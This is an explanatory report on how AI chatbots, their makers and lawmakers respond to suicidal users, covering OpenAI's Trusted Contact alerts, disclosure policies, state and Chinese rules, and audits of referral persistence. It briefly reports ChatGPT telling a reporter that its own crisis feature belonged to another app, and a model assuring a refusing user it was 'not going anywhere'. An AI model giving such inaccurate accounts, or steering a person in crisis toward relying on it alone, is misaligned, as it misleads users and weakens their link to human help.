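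OpenAI says it does not call the police about self-harm by adults, though its terms allow it to. It is unclear whether the promise it made about teenagers in September 2025 still applies.

OpenAI knows how to reach a parent mainly when the accounts are linked. If the rule stands and is read literally, it would therefore send the authorities soonest to teenagers without a linked parent, some of whom have avoided the link because they fear what would happen at home. It could also send the authorities to an adult whom the age system had mistaken for a teenager.

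### Trusted Contact, step by step

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began to offer adults an alert of their own. Trusted Contact works as follows:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, such as a friend, relative or caregiver.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Until they do, the feature is off.
3. OpenAI's automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
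4. When they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives an email, a text or a message in the app.

According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, the brief message says that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and that the contact should check in. The contact can open further details, which say that suicide came up, and follow a link to advice on how to talk about it. OpenAI does not share any of the conversation. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the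 feature is available in most countries, but only on personal accounts.

The user learns of a possible alert before any human has read the conversation. They can then call the friend themselves, which is much better than the friend hearing from a company. They can also close the app, insist that they were joking or remove the friend from their settings. OpenAI does not say in its announcement what reviewers do if the user removes the friend.

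Although an hour is quick for human review, it is a long time in a crisis. The study by Coppersmith and colleagues suggests that an intention to act often fades within a few hours. The contact may therefore see an alert sent on time while the person is still in danger, provided the contact is awake and looks at their phone.

Leaving the conversation out of the alert protects the user's privacy, but the contact then can't tell whether to send a text, drive over or call an ambulance. A frightened contact who knows nothing more may well call an ambulance or the police. The linked advice may help the contact decide. It would also help if the user told the contact beforehand what to do if an alert comes.

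Many users may not know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporter's editor or to several other users she asked. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When the reporter asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature does not yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type that they are suicidal and in significant distress, but it is difficult to start filling in a form at such a time.

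Specialists were divided over alerts to chosen contacts. Holly Wilcox would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. When Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose nonprofit runs peer support groups, asked people with experience of suicidal thoughts or attempts what they wanted from chatbots, they said they wanted to name a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that the feature would reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. They often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them, and a chatbot can't help them choose a contact in the way a trained clinician would.

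If Lockman is right, Trusted Contact will mostly serve people whose friends already know something about the danger. It is still worth having. But an optional feature is weakest at protecting people who keep the danger to themselves, and they are the people the families in the lawsuits want protected.

OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no number. Its announcement contains no figures for alerts, errors or outcomes, and it has reported only "encouraging engagement from families" for the parental alerts. A rough calculation shows why figures would be useful. If one in 100 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users (OpenAI's figure for February 2026) had a trusted contact, and 0.15% of those showed signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, reviewers would have 13,500 cases a week, or about 80 an hour, day and night. The real number could be much lower, because alerts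 require a serious concern, or higher, because people who sign up are probably more likely to need the feature.

OpenAI could publish some of this without identifying anyone. It must know how many alerts it sends and how many its reviewers reject. It could also count how often users remove their contact within a week of an alert, which would be a crude but easy way to estimate how many alerts were unwelcome.

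### What a therapist would have had to do

The Raines argue in their complaint that ChatGPT in effect practised psychology without a licence, and without the human judgement, parental oversight and mandatory safety steps that go with one. When the danger is to the patient, American law does not oblige every therapist who hears such things to tell the family, though many people would say it does.

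The law is strictest about danger to others. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California's statute now applies this duty when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Bellah v. Greenson* in 1978, a California appeal court declined to extend the duty to a psychiatrist whose patient had died by suicide and whose parents argued that he should have warned them.

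When the danger is to the patient, a therapist owes the patient competent care and can face a malpractice claim for failing to provide it. Competent care might mean asking about plans, writing a safety plan, seeing the patient more often, arranging admission to hospital or telling the family. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, permits but does not require a therapist who believes in good faith that a threat is serious and imminent to tell someone who can reasonably prevent it. Cheon and colleagues note that this can include telling the police about a risk of self-harm.

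The claim is therefore roughly right about a patient's last hours but too strong about the months before. If a patient said he had finished his preparations and would die that night, his therapist would have no good defence for doing nothing, and in practice would probably have to call somebody. If an adult patient said every week that she wished she were dead, her therapist could lawfully keep that confidential for years. According to the complaint, California generally requires a parent's involvement before a minor begins treatment, so the parents would usually at least know that their child was seeing a therapist.

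None of this would have helped Rottenberg's therapist, because the law on disclosure matters only after a patient has spoken.

Apart from the new chatbot statutes, AI companies have neither a therapist's duty of confidentiality nor a therapist's duty of care. The federal Stored Communications Act lets providers disclose messages voluntarily in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, though it is unsettled whether the act covers chatbots. Cheon and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior for a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on *Tarasoff*. A duty with exactly the same scope as *Tarasoff* would cover threats to other people but not suicide.

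### When other companies may call the police

The law mostly leaves the decision to the companies, so their own policies matter a great deal. Cheon and colleagues judged six companies' documents against eight criteria, drawn largely from the rules for counselling and private messages. Some criteria are required before a company goes to the authorities without being asked: the harm must be serious, a human must judge the case on facts from the conversation, the company must hand over no more information than necessary, and users must be able to learn the rules in advance. The danger must normally also be imminent and the target identifiable, with narrow exceptions. The remaining criteria are only recommended, and concern who receives the information, how the state may use it, and whether the user is told afterwards.

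| Company | When its documents allow it to disclose a conversation unasked | Police ruled out for self-harm? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk to others (safety notice); safety of users and the public, rights and property (privacy policy) | Yes, in its August 2025 statement, though the privacy policy leaves room |
| Meta | Emergencies such as risk of death or imminent bodily harm; also fraud, rights and property | No |
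| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No |
| Anthropic | A good-faith belief that it would prevent serious harm to any person or to property | No |
| Google | Protection of the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public; recipient not named | No |
| xAI | Protection of anyone's personal safety, or of rights and property; recipient not named | No |

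A "no" in the last column means only that the documents leave the possibility open, not that the company has ever sent police to a suicidal user. Some of the readings also depend on judgement. The three evaluators, who also wrote the study, agreed on 41 of 48 ratings. OpenAI looks stricter than the rest only if its safety notice overrides its privacy policy, and OpenAI has not said that it does.

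The study covers disclosure to the state but not alerts to families. Meta's approach is the closest to OpenAI's, since it alerts parents and plans to contact emergency services. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, was not among the six companies. It faced a similar lawsuit before OpenAI did, and Bloomberg Government reports that the judge let most of that family's claims proceed.

Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies never send self-harm cases to the police, and instead route them to crisis support or emergency services that can reduce the risk. They argue that suicide is not a crime in most places and that fear of forced intervention keeps people from speaking up or seeking help. They class this as a recommendation because HIPAA allows disclosure to the police.

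The reasons are sound but incomplete, because nobody has measured how many people such fears would silence on a chatbot. The study's closest evidence is that people viewed fewer sensitive Wikipedia articles after learning about government surveillance. The recommendation is also hard to follow in much of the United States, where a request for emergency help often brings a police officer. To follow it, a company would have to find out which places have a mobile crisis team, as 988's centres are supposed to do, and decide what to do about users elsewhere.

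### Teenagers, and homes that aren't safe

Meta and OpenAI both treat minors differently from adults, with good reason. Parents are legally responsible for a teenager and often live in the same house, so they can stay up with the teenager that night, make the house safer and arrange a doctor's visit in the morning. Saltz and Leibowicz add that adolescents often lack the means or the awareness to speak up for themselves. The law also gives a 16-year-old only part of an adult's right to keep a crisis private.

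One objection to alerting parents is that some homes are part of the danger. A teenager may be suicidal because of a parent's violence, or because of something that would make a parent throw them out. NHS England's guidance for clinicians allows for this, as do the exceptions to California's requirement that clinicians involve parents. A clinician can check for these dangers before ringing home by asking the teenager what would happen.

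An assistant could ask the same question before an alert went out. OpenAI could also let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a teacher, for reviewers to contact if the conversation suggested trouble at home. Trusted Contact is currently only for adults, so a 17-year-old can't use it to choose an aunt.

A teenager with a dangerous parent may never agree to link accounts, which offers some protection but leaves the teenager without any alert. Telling a parent would still be a sensible default when a teenager seems about to act, because waiting is so risky. The case for telling a parent is weaker when a teenager expresses a passing wish to be dead, which is where the Raines' proposed order would begin. A parent who responds badly that early could teach a 14-year-old not to write such thoughts down.

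### Someone who says it every week

The woman who types "I want to die" on most Sunday nights would be told to call 988 each time, or about 300 times over six years. She has a therapist and a safety plan, so she doesn't need the referral on an ordinary Sunday. The repeated referrals do little harm, except that they convince her ChatGPT isn't listening.

Under the order Irwin seeks, the emergency contact she had named would hear about all 300, because suicidal ideation triggers the alert. Under the Raines' proposal, the parents of a teenager with the same habit would get an alert every week, and ChatGPT might also end the conversation whenever self-harm came up.

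Trusted Contact should suit her better. She can set it up on a good day, choose her sister as her contact and explain to her what the Sunday messages usually mean. A bare wish to be dead probably falls short of a "serious safety concern", so on most Sundays no alert would go out. The outcome depends heavily on whether reviewers can see that she has written the same sentence for years. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT is trained to notice warning signs that emerge over time, but it has not explained how much of a user's history the reviewers read.

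If the woman mentions on the last Sunday that her therapist has moved away or that she has given up her cat, the same history should make that conversation stand out. If the reviewers noticed and sent an alert, her sister would receive the same few words as on any other night. Her sister would have to call and ask about the cat to find out that this time was different. The woman could also have removed her sister as a contact that afternoon.

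The young man who types at three in the morning is in more immediate danger, and the feature would probably do nothing for him. He had never had suicidal thoughts before this week, so he had no reason to name a contact. ChatGPT might suggest that he do it now, but he would have to think of someone, find the setting and send the invitation. Whoever he chose would then have to wake up and accept it in time.

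## Laws and bills on suicidal users of chatbots

State legislatures have begun to regulate what AI companies do when a user says they want to die. Nearly all the laws they have passed require the company to refer the user to a crisis line, which alerts no one else. Other measures would have the company stop the conversation, tell a parent or bring in a human, but few have become law.

| Measure | Trigger | What the company must do | Status |
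|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | In force |
| Laws in 11 other states | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, in varying words | Refer the user to a crisis service | In force in New York and Hawaii, and mostly from 2027 elsewhere |
| California's SB 1119 | A credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child | Notify a linked parent, or connect the child directly to a crisis line | Signed, applies from July 2027 |
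| California's AB 1988 | Two statements of intent or desire to harm oneself or others within 72 hours | Stop the conversation until a human has reviewed it | Failed |
| Federal CHAT Act | Any interaction with a minor that involves suicidal ideation | Tell the parent immediately | Introduced in 2025 |
| China's draft rules | The user explicitly says they will attempt suicide or self-harm | Have a human take over, and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Draft published in December 2025 |

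### Referral laws in twelve states

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with a law on companion chatbots. New York and California passed their laws in 2025, and the other ten states passed theirs in 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027, although Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives 1 October 2026 for Connecticut.

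Under California's SB 243, a company may not offer a companion chatbot in the state without a protocol to stop it from producing suicidal content. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a suicide hotline, text line or similar service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The company must publish the protocol's details. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

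This duty is the same whether a user wishes to be dead or plans to die tonight. The young man at three in the morning and the woman on an ordinary Sunday would get the same kind of notice, even though she has written the same thing for six years.

From July 2027, companies must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they gave in the past year. Because the reports will count notices rather than people, the woman's 52 Sundays will look the same as 52 people in their first crisis. OpenAI's weekly estimate has the same problem. If companies also reported how many users received notices, the state could begin to tell these cases apart.

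Other states word the trigger differently. New York's law covers users who express a desire to self-harm, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*. Connecticut requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or "indicators of self-harm". MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), which predates Hawaii's law, reports that every state law then enacted required companies to make reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Connecticut and Rhode Island add threats to other people, while Georgia and Washington add self-harm related to eating disorders. These additions widen the trigger but don't grade the level of danger to a suicidal user.

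Oregon comes closest to recognising that some users express suicidal thoughts repeatedly. AlgeriaTech's *The Catalyst* (2026) reports that companies there must publish an annual account of how clinical best practice informs their response when a user keeps expressing such thoughts. But they only have to explain their response, so a company could keep giving the same referral every week and describe this in its account.

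Lines for Life, an Oregon nonprofit that runs crisis lines, supported the state's law. Its *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) cites the study of youth suicides after 988 opened, but that study did not test whether a chatbot's referral leads anyone to call.

The laws may change little at the largest companies, because the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested already gave a referral in nearly every first reply. They may matter more for small companion apps that had no protocol. Some states' laws also let users sue. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Oregon, like California, allows private lawsuits with damages of $1,000 per violation.

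### Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion

Many people confide in general-purpose assistants, as Raine and Sophie Rottenberg did, so it matters whether these laws cover such assistants. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), committee staff write that ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots.

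That reading may not hold elsewhere. MultiState reports that several states count a system as a companion chatbot only if it also asks unprompted personal or emotional questions. Most exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship, including virtual assistants. A company in one of these states could argue that its assistant only answers what people ask. If a court agreed, a suicidal user of that assistant would have no legal right to a referral in that state.

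Industry groups have pushed for the narrower definition. The California Broadband & Video Association asked California to copy New York's wording, which covers software built or marketed to simulate a continuing relationship, because a broad definition would catch low-risk tools. That is a reasonable concern for a program that summarises spreadsheets, but New York's wording could also exclude the assistants that most suicidal users are likely to be talking to. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

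### Adam's Law

California has since passed another law for children, named after Adam Raine. The governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and its crisis provisions apply from July 2027. The law requires any company that lets children use a companion chatbot to have a crisis protocol with a clear referral (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

If the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things:

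1. notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so
2. give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent crisis line

A company can therefore comply by providing a direct link to 988, without telling any parent that a child is in imminent danger. But once the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This would spare some families from having to discover the conversations themselves, as Rottenberg's family had to.

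An earlier version of the bill, from June, went further. It required notice to a parent within 12 hours when there was a "substantial risk", according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026). The following month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) listed objections from business groups, including CalChamber and TechNet.

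The final law is much narrower than the order Adam's parents want from the court, which would require a notice whenever a minor expresses any suicidal ideation. In a California State Senate press release, they still welcomed the law as a "serious and much needed step forward".

Under Adam's Law, a 16-year-old who wrote every week that he wished he were dead, but had no plan or intention of acting, would get a referral each time. The company would have no duty to tell his parents. If he wrote that he was about to act, the company would have to tell his parents, connect him to a crisis line, or do both.

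The law allows a company to check for such a change but does not require it to. It requires a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default for children, except for information needed to keep the child safe. A company could therefore keep a record of the boy's usual messages and compare a new one with them.

The exception for dangerous homes is also sensible, but a company can use it only if it knows about the danger, and the law doesn't require the chatbot to ask a teenager what would happen if a parent found out.

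### A pause after the second statement

California also considered a bill that would have stopped the conversation. Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the PAUSE Act, in February 2026. Its sponsor was Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a Los Angeles nonprofit that answers calls to 988. The first version required a 20-minute pause if a user repeated or escalated a statement about self-harm. In April, Pellerin replaced the fixed time with human review.

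The April text, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026) reprints, set out four steps:

1. The company monitors conversations for a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates, in context, an intent or desire to harm oneself or others.
2. After the first such statement, the chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek human support and displays 988's contact details. It also warns that a second statement within 72 hours will stop the conversation.
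3. After a second statement within that time, the chatbot stops replying. A message explains that the pause is meant to interrupt rumination and again points to 988.
4. A human moderator reads the statements in context, decides what to do under the company's published policy and records the reasons. The conversation can't resume before then.

The bill also barred companies from describing the pause as a punishment, or from giving the user any diagnosis or assessment of their risk. It set no deadline for the review. The moderator had to be an employee or agent of the company, but needed no clinical training.

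The word "desire" made the trigger broad, because someone who thinks of suicide without intending to act may still want to harm themselves. A wish to be dead is less clearly covered, since a person can wish not to wake up without wanting to do anything about it, but a cautious company would probably have included it. Pellerin herself passed on feedback that the definition could be too broad, and the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988* (2026) suggested refining it so that low-risk statements were less likely to cause pauses.

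The definition also covered threats to other people, so one procedure applied to two different problems. The privacy committee's staff listed cases of both kinds, including a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without alerting the police. A company's policy for would-be attackers is likely to include calling the police, and under AB 1988 the same policy could cover a suicidal person who had threatened nobody else.

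### Why a crisis service wanted the pause

Didi Hirsch argued that people rely on chatbots during acute distress, but that chatbots can't give proper care to someone in crisis. It cited a Stanford study in which chatbots responded inappropriately to suicidal users, and research at Brown University in which chatbots didn't meet clinical standards even when told to use proven methods. It also cited crisis research showing that timely human help can reduce the danger, often within minutes.

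The organisation's experience of crisis calls gives some support to this last point. Counsellors calm many callers at imminent risk, but those callers are talking to someone. AB 1988 would have stopped one conversation in the hope that the user would start another, and the moderator would have had no duty to speak to the user.

Didi Hirsch also cited the Raine lawsuit, which it said alleges that the chatbot failed to direct Adam to human support. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals conflicts with that account. If the count is right, the case for the pause is arguably stronger, because a user who has ignored 100 referrals might pay attention when the chatbot stops replying.

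According to the bill's findings, research on crisis counselling shows that pauses can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity, but the bill cites no specific study. A counsellor is still there during a pause on a crisis line, so a result from counselling might not apply to someone alone with a chatbot that has stopped responding.

Much of the other evidence before lawmakers concerned what chatbots do wrong. The privacy committee's analysis covers deaths after long conversations with chatbots, reports of psychosis, and a study in *Science* in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. This evidence is a reason to stop chatbots from agreeing with suicidal users, but it doesn't show that suspending the conversation would make those users safer.

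### Three users under the PAUSE Act

A man might tell a chatbot every evening that he wishes he could go to sleep and not wake up, having felt this way for years without any plan to kill himself. If the company counted his statements, it would warn him on Monday and pause the conversation on Tuesday. A moderator would read the messages, find nothing new and presumably let the conversation resume.

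The bill didn't say whether the count starts again after a review, so it's unclear what would happen on Wednesday. If the count restarted, he would get a warning one day and a pause the next, or about 182 pauses a year. If it didn't, every evening after the first would end in a pause, because each statement would fall within 72 hours of the last. Either way, he would probably learn to stop mentioning it. The bill also allowed the company to close his account, which it might do to avoid more reviews.

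By contrast, the woman who writes "I want to die" on most Sunday nights would get a warning each time but no pause, because her messages are at least a week apart. This assumes she wrote the sentence only once a night. If she replied to the warning that she meant it, the conversation could stop within minutes. On the last Sunday, after she had given away her cat, a single "I want to die" would still bring only a warning.

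The young man who means to kill himself before dawn would also get a warning first, however specific his plan. The chatbot would give him 988's details and keep talking. If he said it again, the chatbot would stop replying until a moderator had read the exchange. That review has no deadline, so it could come after dawn. He might call 988, as Didi Hirsch hoped, or he might conclude that nobody was there.

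Because the warning would tell users what triggers the pause, anyone who wanted to keep talking could avoid it by not stating suicidal intent plainly for three days. The rule in effect measured how often users repeated such statements, and people with chronic suicidal thoughts repeat them most. A better version might have sent any statement of intent with a plan to a human immediately, and let a moderator who had reviewed a user's long-standing pattern exempt that user from further pauses until something changed.

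### The opposition and the end of the bill

Nobody registered outright opposition to the bill at the privacy committee's hearing in April, and Calbroadband asked only for a narrower definition. Doctors' and social care groups supported it. The California Academy of Family Physicians called the bill measured and thought companies could comply without undue burden because the technology already existed.

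The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, objected in June. CCIA (2026) argued that the definition could capture speech unrelated to a crisis, and that human review and reporting would threaten the privacy of people discussing sensitive matters. It also thought fixed steps and wording would stop companies from adopting better clinical practice, and asked lawmakers to focus on safety outcomes.

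The objection to fixed steps is fair, given how little evidence there was for these steps. But lawmakers can't easily regulate outcomes instead, because companies rarely learn them.

The privacy objection is partly right. Under AB 1988, employees would have read more conversations, and companies would have had to document every credible crisis expression they detected. But the bill barred identifying information from the annual report to the state, and companies such as OpenAI and Meta already have people read some flagged conversations. The bill would also have made companies publish their policies on notifying contacts or the authorities. Cheon and colleagues found that none of the six companies they studied had done this in any detail. No registered privacy group backed the privacy argument in April, and an industry association made it later.

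Reviewing the conversations would have been a large task. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were in California, and 0.15% of those showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, 18,000 people a week would show such signs. If half of them did so again within 72 hours, moderators would have to review 9,000 cases a week, or about 54 an hour. The bill's lower threshold would have added more cases. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026) estimated costs to the state's health department and courts, but not to the companies.

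The bill passed its first two committees 14–0 and 16–0, then passed the full Assembly but stalled in the Senate. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) lists three committee hearings in June, each cancelled at Pellerin's request. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed the bill as inactive by August. The legislative session has since ended, so Pellerin or another legislator would have to introduce it again.

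### Telling parents and the police

The broadest proposal in Congress for notifying parents is the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced in September 2025. It would require companies to link a minor's companion chatbot account to a parent's account and to tell the parent immediately about any interaction involving suicidal ideation.

That trigger is close to the one the Raines want, so the company would contact the 16-year-old's parents every week. It might also contact them if he asked for help with an essay on a suicidal character, since an "interaction involving suicidal ideation" need not be about the user. Schools that use Gaggle have had the same problem with homework.

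The first of those messages could still be very valuable to a parent who doesn't know the child is suicidal, but Adam's Law gives parents no right to early notice. A law could require that first notice, and further notices only if the child got worse, with an exception for children whose homes are dangerous.

The CHAT Act has not advanced as far as some other federal chatbot bills. In August, Gluck and Fryc listed three that had made progress, and the CHAT Act was not among them. The KIDS Act had passed the House, and the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act (a different bill from the CHAT Act) had each passed a committee.

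New York's legislature has passed a second chatbot bill, S9051, but in August it was not yet among the signed laws.

Legislators have shown less interest in making companies call the police. Gluck and Fryc have a code for bills that require emergency reports to law enforcement, but no bill in their August list has it. The list omits state bills that never passed a chamber, so some legislators may have proposed this requirement without success. Companies can still call the police under their own policies.

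### China's plan for a human to take over

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment. The rules would require a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly said they were going to attempt suicide or harm themselves. The company would also have to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

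The draft's trigger is closer to suicidal intent than to ideation. "I want to die" does not explicitly state a plan to act, so the woman's usual messages might not set it off, although a nervous company could decide that they do. The young man's message clearly would, and somebody would then join his conversation at three in the morning, which none of the American measures would guarantee.

It is less certain that the company could also reach someone who knew him. The draft told companies to collect details of a guardian or emergency contact when minors and elderly users registered, so a 23-year-old might never have given any. Unlike OpenAI's Trusted Contact, the draft did not require adults to opt in before an alert was sent, so some adults' relatives would hear about the crisis without the adult's agreement.

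A human takeover would also require a large staff. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implied that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed suicidal planning or intent. If each needed one half-hour conversation, that would take 600,000 hours a week, or 20,000 workers who each spent 30 hours a week in conversation. Fewer users would meet the draft's stricter trigger, but the service would still need staff on duty at all hours who knew how to talk to suicidal people.

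## How assistants respond today, and what suicidal users want

State laws on chatbots mostly require a referral. The large assistants already give one almost every time, but many users turn it down. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line details while searching online about suicide called. They note that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do after a refusal.

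### When the user says no

Nepal and colleagues used 2,550 conversations to test how long chatbots keep recommending outside help to a suicidal user who declines it. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and answered each recommendation with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Once the chatbot stopped recommending help, or the user had declined ten times, the user asked to change the subject and chatted about medieval history. The researchers counted any suggestion to contact a person or service outside the conversation as a referral, even a passing reminder that 988 exists. They measured a chatbot's persistence as the number of refusals after which it still made a referral.

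The average number of refusals after which a chatbot still repeated its referral ranged from 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the referral after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot still gave a referral after the tenth refusal. The companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

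| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Asked about safety (% of replies to refusals) | Referred again after the change of subject (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 99.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 11.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0 | 97.0 | 82.7 |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

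Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral up to ten times but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply but almost never repeated the referral while the user was refusing it. Its score of 0.01 makes it look less responsive than it was, because the count stopped at the first reply without a referral. After the subject changed, Claude Opus 5.5 returned to the referral in three quarters of conversations, while DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did.

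The chatbots rarely asked why a user was refusing help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. Gatekeeper training teaches people to ask this, because the answer changes what would help. A crisis line number alone doesn't address concerns about cost or about being sent to hospital, for example. Someone who can't afford a therapist might welcome a free service, while someone who is afraid of being sent to hospital needs to know what a counsellor would do if they called.

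The chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 responded to the first refusal by writing that it was "not going anywhere", while also checking whether the user was safe. That promise might comfort a frightened person and keep them talking, but it also gives them less reason to look for anyone else, and gatekeepers are supposed to connect people to help.

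Nobody has tested how persistent an assistant should be in suggesting help. Repeating the suggestion seems to achieve little on its own, as in the Raine case, but dropping the subject after one "no thanks" is hard to defend if the person has just said they will die today. An assistant could instead accept the refusal, ask about the reason, keep checking on safety and suggest a different kind of help later. Nepal and colleagues found no chatbot that was persistent and also attended to safety, was clear about its limits and asked about barriers to getting help.

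### What severity changed

How much a chatbot insisted depended far more on which chatbot it was than on what the user had said. On average, the chatbots sustained 3.0 refusals after a wish to be dead, 3.3 after thoughts of suicide without stated intent, and 4.3 after a statement of intent. The mildest and most serious openings differed by little more than one refusal, while the least and most persistent chatbots differed by almost ten.

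Severity had a larger effect on whether the chatbot recommended help again after the user changed the subject. It did so in 40% of conversations that began with a wish to be dead and 68% of those that began with intent. Comparing conversations with the same chatbot, Nepal and colleagues calculated that intent multiplied the odds of a repeated referral by about ten. Still, in nearly a third of conversations that began with intent, the chatbot discussed the new subject, such as castles or clocks, without recommending help again.

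Newer versions persisted less than older ones in all five product lines that the researchers could compare. Persistence fell most in OpenAI's two lines, by about half. It fell slightly in the Gemini line, from near the maximum, and was already close to zero in the older versions of the two Claude lines. The audit doesn't show why persistence fell. Companies may have trained their models to repeat themselves less because users complained, or the change may be a side effect of training for something else.

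The researchers reached the models through a programming interface, without the instructions and safety features that a consumer app may add. The audit therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have alerted a parent or a trusted contact during such a conversation. Another AI model coded most of the replies, and its coding matched a human rater's on 91% of judgements in a sample of 100.

### A user with a history

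The audit can't show how assistants treat chronic suicidality, because the scripted user had no age, circumstances or past, and each conversation started with no memory of the others. On her first Sunday, the woman who types "I want to die" would look much like this user. By the three-hundredth, an assistant that remembered her might have learned that she always declines the crisis line. It could then ask about her safety plan instead, or stop asking anything.

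Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, came closer to testing how a model responds to a history of suicidality. They asked 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one message at a time, in an order that varied between clients. The risk factors included three that many chronically suicidal people could report: a past suicide attempt, earlier suicidal thoughts and a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The participants then judged each reply.

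The model invited the client to say more in only 14% of its replies, and did so less often as disclosures accumulated, even though it became more likely to acknowledge the risk. When a client mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 5% if this was the first disclosure and 0.8% if it was the seventh. The model acknowledged earlier suicidal thoughts, the fact most relevant to chronic suicidality, only 27% of the time when they were the first disclosure, compared with 85% for past self-injury.

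Because each message added one more risk factor, the experiment can't separate the effect of a worse history from that of a longer conversation. It also tested only one model, from 2025. Most of the newer chatbots in the 2026 audit behaved differently, offering to continue the conversation in more than 80% of their replies to refusals. The exceptions, Grok 4.7 and two versions of Gemini Flash, also kept recommending help the longest. People who confide in one of these may still feel pushed away.

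For a chronically suicidal person, the assistant also has to notice a change from what is normal for them. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested a similar skill within a single conversation. They wrote a chat about everyday tasks, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and added five small signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In some versions the user mentioned all five in one message, and in others the user spread them over 21 messages. Three community mental health support workers decided what a good reply would be.

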